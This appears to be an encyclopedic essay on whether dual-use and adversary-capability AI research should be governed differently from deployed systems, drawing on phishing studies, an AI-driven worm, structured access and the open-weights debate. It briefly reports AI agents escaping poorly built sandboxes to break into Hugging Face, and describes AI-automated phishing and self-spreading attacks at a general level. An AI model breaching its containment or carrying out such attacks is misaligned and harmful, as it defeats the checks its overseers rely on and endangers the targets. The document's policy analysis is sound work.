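# Dual-use AI research: should studying what attackers could do be governed differently from deployed systems?

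## What dual-use AI research is and where research ends

Dual-use AI research is research on artificial intelligence whose results can serve both beneficial and harmful purposes. For example, a program that finds flaws in software helps engineers repair them and criminals break in. Some of this research, called adversary-capability research, deliberately examines what a hostile person, state or AI system could do. It ranges from analysis on paper to working prototypes of an attack. Governments, universities, funders and AI companies have to decide what rules should apply to such work, and whether they should resemble the rules for AI systems that people can already use.

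Policymakers can choose between two broad kinds of rule. A research control governs which studies people may fund, perform or publish, such as refusing a grant. A use control governs who may obtain a system or material and what they may do with it, such as requiring a company to check its customers' identities. Choosing between them is harder because people disagree about where research stops and use begins.

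### Dual use, research of concern and information hazards

"Dual use" has two meanings that writers often conflate. In export law, it refers to items with both civilian and military applications. In research ethics, it refers to work that can do both good and harm. This second meaning is very broad. Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023), in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, point out that a kitchen knife would qualify, although nobody blames the manufacturer for a stabbing. They suggest also requiring a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm.

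Biologists already had a narrower category, dual-use research of concern (DURC), for research whose results someone could directly misapply to cause serious harm. The National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017) treats DURC as a fraction of life sciences research. The word "directly" is important. A better general-purpose language model helps fraudsters along with everyone else, but they still have to build the fraud themselves, whereas a program that picks victims, writes to them and records who clicked leaves them very little to build.

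Grinbaum and Adomaitis would extend the category to research on powerful language models in general, which is hard to reconcile with their own complaint about breadth. In *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) apply it more narrowly, to AI agents that break into computer systems. Their example is a research model able to sabotage critical infrastructure on its own, which they would keep unpublished and test only in isolation.

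An information hazard is a risk that arises because true information spreads. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term its standard definition, and Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, sorted such hazards by what passes from one person to another. Three of his types bear on AI research:

- A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. Working attack code is the obvious counterpart in computing.
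- An idea hazard comes from a general idea without the details. Sometimes the bare demonstration that a thing is possible encourages others to replicate it.
- An attention hazard comes from pointing at something already public. An adversary has countless ways to do harm and must search for the good ones, so a list of a society's worst weaknesses shortens the search.

Hiding information can also create an attention hazard, since an adversary who notices the attempt may infer that the secret is valuable. Bostrom catalogued these hazards but didn't try to estimate how common or grave they are, or how they compare with the benefits of the same information. Calling a finding an information hazard therefore doesn't settle whether anyone should suppress it. Deciding that also requires estimating what researchers call uplift, which is how much a tool or publication increases someone's ability to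 cause harm beyond what they already had.

### Three activities under one name

People use "research on what attackers could do" for three rather different activities.

Analysis on paper is the kind of dual-use AI research that requires the fewest resources. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) built on a 2017 workshop in Oxford for *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which considered only technology that existed or seemed plausible within five years. They predicted that AI would weaken the trade-off between how many people an attack reaches and how well it works. One of their examples was spear phishing, in which an attacker tailors a deceptive message to its recipient to extract a password or other sensitive data. Work like this produces scenarios and recommendations, so any hazard comes from the ideas and the attention it draws.

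A second activity is measuring an existing system's dangerous abilities. One common design is the uplift study, which the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as comparing how people perform a task with and without an AI system. Other studies test the system alone. *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026), for instance, extends research on AI-generated phishing from emails to the fake websites they link to.

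The third is building a working offensive prototype. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a self-replicating program that uses a language model to devise a new attack for each machine it reaches. It spread to more than half of the machines in an isolated test network without human direction. Nobody had previously known whether such a worm was a near-term danger or only speculation. The research answered that question, but it also created a working worm.

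Measuring an attack from end to end usually means building one. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) tested how persuasive the models of the day were by writing a tool that searched the web for each target, composed a personal email, sent it and logged the clicks. Among 101 participants, the click rate was 54% for the fully automated emails, 54% for emails by human experts and 12% for ordinary phishing. The tie with the experts deserves some caution because they wrote one message for their whole group, while the tool wrote a different one for each person.

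The same project also tested language models as defenders. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 97.25% of 363 phishing emails and raised no false alarms, though the set included only 18 legitimate emails that it could have wrongly flagged. The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), presents the work as a dual-use study covering both attack and defence.

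### From a question to a victim

A finding passes through several stages before it hurts anyone, and someone can intervene at each.

| Stage | What now exists | Control possible |
|---|---|---|
| Question | A plan to test something | Refusing or reshaping the project |
| Experiment | Results, perhaps a working tool | Containment, consent, limits on what the team builds |
| Publication | An account that others can read | Delay, omission of details |
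| Code or model weights | Something that runs | Withholding, or sharing with vetted people |
| Access | Outsiders able to run it | Identity checks, limits on requests |
| Use | Attacks on real targets | Monitoring, technical defences, criminal law |

Suppose a university team asks whether a language model, given only employees' email addresses, can write messages that those employees will click on. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) ran a study much like this in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*.

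A funder or an ethics board could reject the project. That would leave the size of the threat unknown without keeping the idea from attackers, because Brundage and colleagues published it in 2018.

**Experiment.** The team can choose among designs with very different risks. It could generate phishing messages without sending them. According to Czybik and colleagues, an earlier researcher did this with emails written for more than 600 members of the British Parliament. This harmed nobody, but it didn't show whether the emails would have worked. After an ethics review, Heiding and colleagues sent theirs to volunteers who expected targeted marketing and learned the truth afterwards. Czybik and colleagues ran their test within a university's phishing-awareness training, in coordination with its security team and data protection office, and reached about 7,700 people. Generic phishing drew clicks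 from 3.9% of recipients, AI-personalised messages from 10.0%, and messages personalised by hand from 24.2%. The AI-personalised messages cost about three cents each.

Those figures also show why uplift depends on who receives it. A criminal who used to send generic mail would get well over twice the clicks. One who already wrote good personal emails by hand would get worse emails but could send thousands of them.

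**Publication.** The team might report the click rates and leave out the method. The usual compromise in computer security is coordinated disclosure, in which researchers first tell those who can fix a flaw, then publish after an agreed delay. This works best when someone is responsible for the flaw and can fix it, as when a software company issues a patch. Phishing exploits the reader, so the most the team can do is warn employers and mail providers. Guan and colleagues faced a similar difficulty with their worm, which can exploit many weaknesses. They informed the Canadian government and removed parts of the design from the paper before publishing it.

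**Code or model weights.** Releasing the code lets an outsider run the tool without having to rebuild it from a description. Czybik and colleagues describe their workflow and print their prompts in their paper, but they restrict access to the software. Its record, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (2025), offers access only to official security institutions and academic collaborators, on request, after ethical review and under confidentiality agreements. Developers face the same choice with the model itself. If they release it as an open-weight model, anyone can download its trained parameters, and the developers can no longer control its use.

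**Access.** The team could keep the tool on its own server and let approved outsiders send it requests. This is called structured access, which means letting selected people use a model, dataset or method under conditions, without releasing it to everyone. The host can keep logs and cut off anyone who misuses the tool. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) describes how control can be lost when people can download a model. Users of early versions of Stable Diffusion, a downloadable image generator, could disable its safety filter by deleting a few lines of code. However, restricting one tool doesn't stop attackers from using substitutes. The attacker Czybik and colleagues imagined runs open models on private machines, so no AI company can refuse the requests.

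**Use.** Finally, someone sends the messages to people who never agreed to a test. Prosecutors, mail filters and employers' precautions apply at this stage. BIFOLD, the Berlin AI institute where some of the Czybik team work, repeats the study's advice to reduce the personal information that strangers can link to a person online, include personalised attacks in training, and plan for some accounts being compromised anyway. Anderljung and Hazell use the term "Misuse Chain" for the sequence from an actor acquiring a capability, through the harm, to society's response. Research controls cannot affect its last two links.

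Research controls clearly cover the question, the experiment and the publication, while use controls cover access and use. Code and weights could fall under either. Scientists post code so that others can check their results, which makes it part of publication, but someone could also use the same file as a product for sending phishing emails.

Deployment means making an AI system available for use outside the team that studies it, whether to staff, customers or the public. A phishing tool on a public code site is deployed by that definition, even though it has no customers, terms of service or company behind it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has a separate entry for "model release", which covers making a model available for others to "use, study, or modify", and people who download a model may plan to do any of these. Research and deployment are better seen as the ends of a scale,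 with a tool that never leaves the laboratory at one end, a public service at the other, and restricted repositories and openly posted prototypes in between.

The posted prototype is much closer to deployment than its academic origin suggests. Happe and colleagues report that by July 2026 an attacker had used an open-source harness (software that lets a language model act on a computer) to break into Thailand's Ministry of Finance. The attacker didn't need any vendor's permission to run the harness.

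### Purpose, venue and maturity

Rule-makers who want a sharp line anyway tend to use one of three tests.

One test is purpose, which counts work done to understand or prevent harm as research. But other people can use that work for a different purpose. Anderljung and Hazell recount how two researchers took a drug-discovery program that normally penalised toxicity and reversed the setting. Within hours, on an old laptop, it had listed more than 40,000 toxic molecules. In *When Intent Isn't Enough*, the bioethicist Williams-Jones argues that focusing on what researchers meant to do misses the risks that arise as their work circulates and others repurpose it. Intent is still a fair basis for judging a researcher, but it predicts rather little about what strangers will do with the results.

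Another test is venue, meaning who does the work, where, and with whose money. Venue appeals largely because it is easy to check, but it leaves gaps. The American DURC policies that the National Academies examined in 2017 did not cover institutions without federal funding, so the same experiment could fall inside or outside the rules depending on who hosted it. A university ethics board can bind the phishing team but has no authority over a hobbyist. Legislators who exempt "research" from AI laws also have to choose among these tests.

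The remaining test is maturity, or how close the work has come to a functioning attack. Guan and colleagues applied a version of it to their own work when they chose not to give their worm a way to hide its tracks, since they could prove their point without one. The United States Government's *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) also leans this way, since it does not prohibit in silico research (research done entirely on computers) unless an entity of concern takes part. Maturity tracks danger better than the other two tests, but it overlooks idea hazards, and descriptions of attacks are becoming easier to turn into working tools. The worm turned public advisories about newly discovered flaws into working attacks, using a model whose training had ended before the flaws were disclosed.

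Whether and when the phishing tool stops being research depends on the test. Under the purpose test, it remains research even after its makers post it publicly, provided they meant to help defenders. Under the venue test, it stops being research when it leaves the university. Under a maturity test, it stops even earlier, on the day it first works, before anyone outside the laboratory has seen it.

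It is therefore more useful to ask which of the six stages, from the question to the use, should have rules, and whether some should have stricter rules than others. Deciding whether the tool "is research" doesn't settle which rules it should face.

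## The arguments for restricting uses and leaving research free

Some prominent computer scientists and technology investors would regulate only how people use AI systems and leave researchers free to choose what they study, test and publish. Most of them discuss AI in general and rarely mention research on what attackers could do. Five arguments support their position. Some justify the research but not its publication, while others would justify even releasing a working model to everyone.

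### Harm comes from use

The simplest argument runs as follows:

1. AI research hurts nobody until someone uses the result to do harm.
2. Rules should apply to the activity that does the harm and to the people who carry it out.
3. Therefore, rules should apply to uses of AI and not to research on it.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who was Meta's chief AI scientist until the end of 2025, has for years defended versions of the view that governments should restrict uses of AI and leave research free. His latest statements concern finished models. *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November LeCun accused Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, of exaggerating the dangers of open models so that governments would outlaw them. Anthropic replies that it never sought a ban. *LeCun blasts Fable and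 Mythos bans* (Kitson, 2026) quotes his reaction in June to an American ban on foreigners' use of two Anthropic models: "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no."

He was more direct about research in 2023. According to TechRadar's *AI is not the problem but regulation might be a big one*, he told Wired that he saw no sense in regulating AI research and development, and that companies using AI would still have to obey their industries' existing rules. PYMNTS's *Meta Science Chief Says AI Still Has Much to Learn* quotes him calling such regulation "incredibly counterproductive". He had expressed this view at least as early as 2021, in an interview in The Star's *Facebook AI guru says regulate its use, not the tech*.

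In his 2023 *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng compares AI to the electric motor. A motor can drive a blender, a car or the machinery in a bioweapons laboratory, and he thinks it makes sense to regulate medical devices and weapons but not motors. He defines a model that engineers are still testing in a company's data centre as technology. It becomes an application when someone uses it to build software for a particular purpose, such as medical diagnosis.

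The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has turned the same idea into a legislative programme. In *The Little Tech Agenda for AI*, Perault and McCune (2025) argue on the firm's behalf for rules on harmful use instead of model development. The first of nine items in the firm's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* is to punish harmful uses. The list also includes a national standard for model transparency, so the firm accepts some duties for developers. The firm invests in startups that would bear the cost of stricter rules.

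"Regulate use" can mean a government punishing people who misuse a system or restricting who can obtain it, and people who say it often want only one of these. In June, LeCun attacked an American ban even though it left research alone and restricted only who could use two finished models. His position is closer to punishing misuse and letting nearly everyone have the technology.

In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan explain why someone might prefer only to punish misuse. They object that limits on what companies may release burden people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, and deny the public access in order to stop a few criminals. They count this burden as one of three features that make an intervention "extraordinary", along with acting on harms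 that haven't yet happened and bypassing the normal legislative process. Each feature raises the justification they would demand, but none rules an intervention out.

The strongest reply is that restricting use may come too late. LeCun's outburst in November was a response to a video of Amodei's 2023 testimony to Congress. Faisal recounts that Amodei had warned that once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can monitor their use or take them back. The same is true of a published method. Punishing attackers afterwards works tolerably well for phishing, where each attack is small and the police can learn from one case before the next. It works much less well for a single attack that does enormous damage, or for an attacker in a country that won't prosecute.

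LeCun faced this objection in the World Economic Forum's *Debating Technology*, a public discussion in Davos while he was still at Meta. The moderator, Ina Fried, said Meta couldn't enforce its acceptable-use rules on models it gave away, because "Once it's out, it's out." LeCun answered that Meta trained and tested its models to avoid harmful output before releasing them, but he conceded "there is a limit to how well that works". Later in the discussion, he called language models intrinsically unsafe, though not particularly dangerous, because they weren't very smart.

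That defence depends on what models can do, and it has weakened. By 2026 a language model was smart enough to guide the worm that Guan and colleagues built. LeCun had already conceded in *Testimony of Yann LeCun* (2023) that not every model should be open, though he told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that openness makes AI safer on the whole. That suggests he and Amodei disagree about where the threshold lies and whether anyone has reached it.

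A second reply, against the first premise, is that a research system can do harm before anyone releases it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, Forlini (2026) reports LeCun's response that the agents did what people had asked of them, that the sandboxes meant to confine them were "leaky and horribly designed", and that OpenAI could have prevented the break-in. He may well be right, but a duty to build better sandboxes is a rule about how developers run experiments, and Ng's line between technology and application would exclude such a rule.

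Ng's partial answer is to make rules stricter as an application's reach grows. A company whose chatbot has 100 million users would face more scrutiny than a research project testing on 100 people. For attack tools, though, the number of users is a poor guide to the number of victims, because a single user can release a worm that infects many computers.

### Nobody can predict what a finding will be used for

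Ng's motor also illustrates the argument that a reviewer cannot restrict a study sensibly without knowing what people will do with the result. Much AI research produces general abilities whose uses nobody can list in advance, so a reviewer would be guessing, and would block harmless work while approving some that turns out to be dangerous.

In *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) suggest assessing risks when a project begins, as ethics boards do in medicine, but acknowledge that this is hard for general-purpose research.

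The unpredictability of a model's uses can also support an argument against regulating uses alone. Jeremie Harris, co-founder of the consultancy Gladstone AI, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that nobody could count all the uses of ChatGPT (openparliament.ca). He concluded that regulating uses one at a time would be a losing game of "whac-a-mole", and that some risks come from the model itself. He wanted rules on both uses and models. If uses are unpredictable, a regulator listing forbidden uses has much the same problem as a grant reviewer trying to foresee how research will be used.

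The argument is weakest for adversary-capability research, because the team often names the harmful use in its own proposal. Guan and colleagues set out to build a worm. The makers of the drug-discovery program that later listed toxic molecules could hardly have foreseen that result, but the two researchers who reversed its setting knew they were asking for toxic molecules. A reviewer would have recognized the harmful use from a one-page description of either the worm project or the reversal.

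*Reconciling Regulation with Scientific Autonomy in Dual-use Research* (Evans, Selgelid and Simpson, 2022) notes that in 2016 the American government's biosecurity advisory board concluded that scientists should not conduct some studies at all, because the risk of releasing a new pathogen outweighed the possible benefits. Reviewers of AI research can likewise predict some of the risk of a project whose purpose is to make an attack work, although knowing its aim doesn't tell them how much it would help an attacker. Knowing the aim helps less with studies that measure an existing model's abilities, because the team doesn't know what it will find.

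### Openness serves security

The Reagan administration faced a similar problem in 1985, when officials feared that the Soviet bloc was improving its weapons with American technology, some of which it could learn about from openly published research. The administration responded with National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189).

The directive defends openness on security grounds. American security depends partly on a lead in science and technology, and that lead depends on researchers being able to exchange ideas, so restrictions on basic research would weaken the country they were supposed to protect. Under the directive, the products of fundamental research stay unrestricted as far as possible. If national security requires control, the government has to classify the work, so scientists don't have to guess at vague limits on research that is officially public. According to Evans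 and colleagues, this protection has historically covered any life sciences work in an unclassified laboratory that scientists intend to publish in journals.

LeCun gave senators an updated version of this argument in 2023. He argued that if American companies shared their current models, they would improve those models faster than adversaries could obtain and build on them.

The best support for the argument comes from the history of encryption. As Kapoor and Narayanan recount, the American government feared that encryption would let criminals communicate beyond the reach of the police. It restricted exports of encryption software, proposed guaranteed government access to encrypted messages, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released such software. Courts and later administrations undid these restrictions. Encryption went on to secure online banking and commerce,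 so the restrictions, though meant to improve security, would have left many people less secure if they had lasted.

However, the case for openness in science as a whole may not apply to every paper. A country could publish nearly all of its research and keep its lead while withholding a handful of results. Evans and colleagues imagine a laboratory that discovers an easy way to make a pathogen as contagious, deadly and untreatable as smallpox. Publishing the method could be catastrophic, whatever the general benefits of open science.

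The argument also fits some adversaries better than others. In 1985 the worry was a rival state with its own laboratories, and staying ahead of such a rival does provide protection. Staying ahead does little to protect a hospital whose attacker has downloaded last year's tool. LeCun's version also relies on a lead that is short. Kapoor and Narayanan, who share his view of restrictions, estimate that the most advanced models are at most a few months ahead of what is publicly available.

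Classification has drawbacks that partly justify the directive's sparing use of it. Evans and colleagues think secret research can be productive and that many scientists find its conditions tolerable. But the scientists may lose public credit and patents, and critics have blamed nuclear secrecy for holding back civilian nuclear power. Evans and colleagues would limit classification to a narrow class of projects.

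### Defenders need to know what attackers can do

Defenders of computer systems can fix only the weaknesses they know about, and they often find them by attacking the systems with the same tools and knowledge a criminal would use. Restricting research into attacks therefore deprives defenders of those tools and knowledge, while criminals ignore the restrictions.

Ng argues that if AI exposes flaws more easily, defenders gain, because people patch exposed flaws. Kapoor and Narayanan offer more evidence from two kinds of program that find flaws on a scale no human could match. Fuzzers bombard software with odd inputs until something breaks, and symbolic execution engines work out which inputs would put a program into a dangerous state. Both have been freely available for years. Attackers could have used them just as well, but defenders knew their own systems better and paid for much of the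 development, and the programs became standard defensive tools.

People who want rules only on uses have another reason to protect this research, although they seldom mention it. Ng wants government agencies to list the steps in each possible catastrophe, estimate the probability of each step and multiply the probabilities, so that regulators can concentrate on realistic threats. Some of those probabilities have to come from experiments on what attackers can do. Without such experiments, a regulator would have to rely on intuition to decide which uses to restrict.

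The argument has limits, because knowing about a weakness helps only those who can fix it. Kapoor and Narayanan expect real danger for schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies, and they recall a time in the internet's history when 15-year-olds could knock major shopping sites offline. Ng makes a similar exception for cases where a state with advanced AI attacks a regional bank.

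The other limit is that defenders can be given the information they need without everyone else getting it. Evans and colleagues suggest telling only those who need it to develop protection. They describe a team that reported what looked like a new strain of botulinum toxin, the most lethal toxin known. The apparent new strain had no known antitoxin, and the team agreed to withhold its genetic sequence until there was one. The sequence came out in 2015, along with the discovery that an existing antitoxin worked.

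This was possible because very few people make antitoxins. But every employer with an email system has to defend against phishing, and no researcher can brief all of them in confidence. So the argument strongly supports studying what attackers could do, and gives weaker support to publishing all of that research immediately, though the case for publication grows with the number of people who have to protect themselves.

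### Freedom of inquiry and fallible censors

The remaining argument doesn't depend on open research having security benefits. Scientists' freedom to choose, perform and publish their work is valuable, both in itself and for the knowledge it produces. Anyone with the power to restrict that freedom will sometimes use it badly, so governments shouldn't have that power.

Evans and colleagues reject the conclusion but take the premises seriously. Some censors act in bad faith, as when officials at the US Environmental Protection Agency tried in 2003 to suppress data on the human causes of climate change. Even honest officials will tend to exaggerate risks and discount benefits, because the public will blame them for permitting a study that leads to disaster but won't thank them for permitting one that leads to a cure. Scientists who can't tell what an agency will consider dangerous may then avoid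 safe projects, which is known as a chilling effect.

Legislators can draw such rules very broadly when they are frightened. Kapoor and Narayanan recount that after the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have criminalised putting any description of bomb-making on the internet. Congress eventually passed a version that covered only people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime, in effect replacing a rule about information with a rule about use.

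In reply, Evans and colleagues cite another bomb-making example, from the philosopher Thomas Scanlon. Instructions for making explosives from household materials may lead to violence, and so may a revolutionary pamphlet. Scanlon thought a free people could accept a ban on the instructions but not on the pamphlet, because banning the pamphlet takes away citizens' right to decide for themselves what to believe. Banning the instructions only makes it harder to carry out a plan that no reasonable person defends. Evans and colleagues put technical recipes for a pandemic in the same category as the explosives instructions.

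This gives a fairly useful test for AI. Working attack code resembles the instructions. A paper arguing that language models have made fraud cheap is much closer to the pamphlet. It may give criminals ideas, but citizens need it to judge companies and governments. In Bostrom's terms, Scanlon's reasoning can justify withholding some data hazards but very few idea hazards.

Evans and colleagues would hold any remaining restrictions on research to strict scrutiny, a standard from American free-speech law. A government could censor research only to serve a compelling public interest, with a rule drawn narrowly for that purpose, and only if no less restrictive measure would work. They would also give the decision to a body independent of the agencies with a stake in it. Their example of what to avoid is the National Institutes of Health, which funded controversial experiments on viruses and also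 coordinated the board that advised on them.

### Scientists are fallible too

Evans and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that scientists judge research well, even if officials judge it badly. Most biologists lack the security knowledge needed to estimate the risk of misuse, and the estimate sometimes requires classified information that they can't see. Scientists also advance their careers by publishing, and publishers profit from it.

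Their example is a 2005 paper on the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed at least 50 million people. The biosecurity board voted unanimously for publication. The editor of *Science* then said he would have published the paper even if the board had voted against it. The episode shows that an influential editor felt free to ignore the board, though not that publishing was a mistake, since the board approved it.

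In AI, researchers who study cyberattacks are often security specialists themselves, so the charge of ignorance is weaker against them than against virologists. It may be stronger against general AI developers. Forlini reports that LeCun himself believes many AI laboratories lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity, which is hard to reconcile with his view that research should be left to them.

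Incentives also vary more than in biology. An academic gains by publishing, but a company may gain by keeping a valuable result secret and calling this caution. Whittlestone and Ovadya want established procedures for publication decisions partly to prevent that excuse. Officials probably restrict too much, academics too little, and companies whatever suits them commercially, which is a reason not to let any one group decide alone.

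### Positions in between

The Montréal Declaration, a set of principles for responsible AI, recommends restricting access when misuse is likely and would endanger the public, but it also requires AI research to remain open to everyone. Whittlestone and Ovadya think people can follow both principles if they stop treating publication as a yes-or-no choice.

Whittlestone and Ovadya divide the release decision into what a team releases, when, and to whom. Several teams have already used these options separately. Guan and colleagues limited the content by removing parts of their worm's design from the paper, the botulinum researchers chose the timing, and Czybik and colleagues restricted who could get their software. Whittlestone and Ovadya also point out that few AI laboratories publish everything another team would need to run their systems, often for practical or commercial reasons, so complete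 openness was never really the norm.

Toby Shevlane developed the third option in *Structured Access* (2022). People debating publication had treated an AI model as information that its makers either share or keep. Shevlane argued that a model is also a tool, which people can use remotely without being able to copy it, study how it works or remove its safeguards. This answers much of the irreversibility objection, because the host can withdraw access later.

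Structured access, however, gives the company hosting the model a lot of power. The company decides who counts as a legitimate researcher, and an outsider who wants to check a published result may need more than the ability to send requests. Structured access also protects nobody once someone else releases an equivalent model. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that early testing and limited access could give defenders time to prepare, but they expect that to be months rather than years.

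Differential technology development concerns the order in which people invent things. In a 2022 paper of that name, Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues proposed delaying technologies that increase risk and speeding up those that reduce it. Risk-reducing technologies included those that defend against a danger, make a dangerous technology safer or replace it with something less risky. Their model was clean energy, which governments have promoted ahead of more polluting sources. A funder who followed the principle might pay for a good phishing detector before a better phishing generator.

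This requires some ability to tell which technologies will be harmful, which contradicts the second argument. Sandbrink and colleagues claimed only that such predictions are sometimes possible, and that changing the order in which technologies are developed can help even after a harmful one has begun to spread. Separating harmful projects from protective ones may be harder in AI than in energy. Heiding and colleagues used language models both to write phishing emails and to detect them in a single project, and a funder could not easily have paid for only one half.

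Kapoor and Narayanan would keep the acceleration but drop most of the delay, an approach they call resilience. It includes paying people to report software flaws, checking orders for synthetic biological material, and using AI to look for weaknesses in hospitals and power grids before criminals do. They say governments have neglected resilience because it needs money, legislation and cooperation among many agencies, whereas the executive branch can restrict a few companies on its own authority.

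### Disputes about facts and disputes about values

Whittlestone and Ovadya suspect that this disagreement comes partly from different values but mostly from different beliefs about how great the risks are, how well restrictions work, and how soon more dangerous systems will arrive.

Much of the disagreement between LeCun and Amodei is empirical. Both accept that some models should stay closed, but they differ over how dangerous current ones are, and evidence could in principle change either man's mind. Evidence could also show whether an attacker would soon have found a withheld result anyway, whether defenders gain more than attackers from a published method, and how long a restriction holds before someone releases a substitute.

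Other disagreements would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. Two people could accept the same estimate of how many attacks a restriction would prevent and still disagree about whether it is fair to limit an innocent developer because of what strangers might do. They could also disagree about how much freedom of inquiry matters beyond its practical benefits, and about how cautious to be. Evans and colleagues would censor research that might kill billions of people even if the censorship only partly worked. Kapoor and Narayanan demand stronger justification for any restriction based on anticipated harm, particularly when investment in resilience could address the same danger.

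The argument about concentration of power depends partly on how far restrictions would strengthen a few companies and governments, which is a factual question. It also depends on a value judgment about whether that would be worse than a certain number of additional attacks.

Events since 2019 have largely settled one factual question, which is how soon much more capable AI systems would arrive. Whittlestone and Ovadya wrote that year that rules for publishing dangerous AI research would be worth developing early if such systems were coming soon, and less so if they were far off. The model in dispute at the time was GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI had declined to release in full. By 2026, OpenAI's agents were breaking into another company's computers.

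## How a published finding reaches attackers and defenders

Publishing a finding gives it to attackers and defenders at the same time, so its effect on security depends on which group can do more with it. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, list the factors that decide this. They deliberately leave out the other benefits of publication, such as economic growth and scientific progress, which might make a finding worth publishing even if it helps attackers more than defenders.

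### What attackers gain

Publication gives attackers little if they would have obtained the knowledge anyway, a factor Shevlane and Dafoe call counterfactual possession. Attackers might discover the result themselves, learn it from each other, or read it in another group's paper. Researchers often justify publishing by saying that another group is about to. Shevlane and Dafoe would disregard that excuse, because every team could make it. They want researchers to ask what decision they would like the whole field to make. This is good advice for a funder or conference, which can set a policy for many teams, but it is less useful to a single team that expects a rival to publish next month regardless.

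To use a finding, attackers must also come across it and understand it, and they may need money, equipment or skills that the paper doesn't supply. Sometimes they can use defensive research to evade defences. For example, a criminal who reads how a filter recognises phishing emails can learn what to avoid.

Publication most helps people who can apply a result but couldn't have discovered it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". An intelligence agency with its own researchers may already know the result, and a petty criminal may not understand it.

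Who a published finding helps depends on what the team releases. A new idea mainly helps skilled groups that were close to having it themselves. Working code helps people who couldn't have written it, and a trained model's weights help people who couldn't have afforded the training. Czybik and colleagues described their phishing method but restricted the software, which made the method harder to use for unskilled criminals but only slightly harder for anyone able to rebuild the tool.

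### What defenders gain

Defenders may also have known about a finding before it was published. A warning is valuable when a system has many hidden weaknesses and nobody knows which one matters, but it is nearly worthless when a technology has one obvious misuse. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that large technology companies employ many AI researchers and might well discover a result before attackers do.

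If the finding is news to defenders, its value depends on whether a remedy exists, how many people will work on it and how easily it spreads. A remedy spreads easily when one person can apply it for everybody, as when a website's owner changes its code. In 2003, by contrast, a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was to replace the lock system in each building, and locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility. Some findings have no real remedy. For example, a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge helps a country build a bomb but doesn't help neighboring countries protect themselves from one.

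Even when a remedy exists, it may not stop every attack. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI agents could exploit and repair 209 publicly known software flaws. An agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.5 exploited 201 and repaired 178, while one running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 exploited 167 and repaired 120. A third, running an older OpenAI model, repaired slightly more than it exploited, though that difference could be due to chance. After an agent had blocked the original attack, a different attack on the same software still worked in 92 of 524 checks, although some of those checks may have involved repairs that the agent hadn't finished.

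### Why software flaws are a poor guide to AI

Shevlane and Dafoe were writing soon after OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 in 2019. OpenAI called this "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security, and its critics used that field's arguments for openness. Two master's students at Brown University built and released their own version to show that holding it back was futile. One of them noted that security researchers often wait only about a month before publishing a software flaw, while OpenAI had waited several months.

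The arguments for publishing software flaws are fairly sound. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers can also find such flaws without much difficulty, so keeping them secret offers little protection.

Much AI misuse exploits ordinary human behaviour. Shevlane and Dafoe discuss a case in which criminals faked a chief executive's voice on the phone to trick a company into sending money. The scam exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is useful and can't be patched like a software flaw. Software that detects artificial speech might help, but someone would have to monitor calls, and it would sometimes flag real people. Attackers can also adapt to detectors. The researchers who built Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, found that after they removed the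 articles their detector caught, it had more trouble with the rest unless they retrained it on many new examples.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication would reduce security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. They reasoned from examples and did not count attacks. Their conclusion fits some AI research better than the rest, because they were mostly thinking of systems that imitate people, as phishing tools still do. AI systems now also find software flaws, which programmers can patch in the usual way. The effect of publication therefore probably depends more on whether an attack exploits people or code than on whether it involves AI.

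### When hiding works

In *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, the law professor Peter Swire (2001) tries to explain why soldiers value secrecy while computer security experts distrust it. He compares a hidden defence to a pit covered with leaves. The pit may catch the first intruder, but anyone who escapes will walk around it next time and can warn others. Hiding a defence therefore works best when attackers get only one try, learn nothing from it and can't talk to each other.

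Computer systems rarely meet those conditions. When Swire wrote, the American military was already reporting more than 10,000 attacks a month on its computers. Hackers can practise on their own copies of a program at almost no cost, then post what they learn online. Swire nevertheless thinks that passwords and encryption keys should be secret, and that surveillance can stay hidden longer than a pit because an intruder may never notice the camera.

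Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, went on to sort disclosures by how much they help each side.
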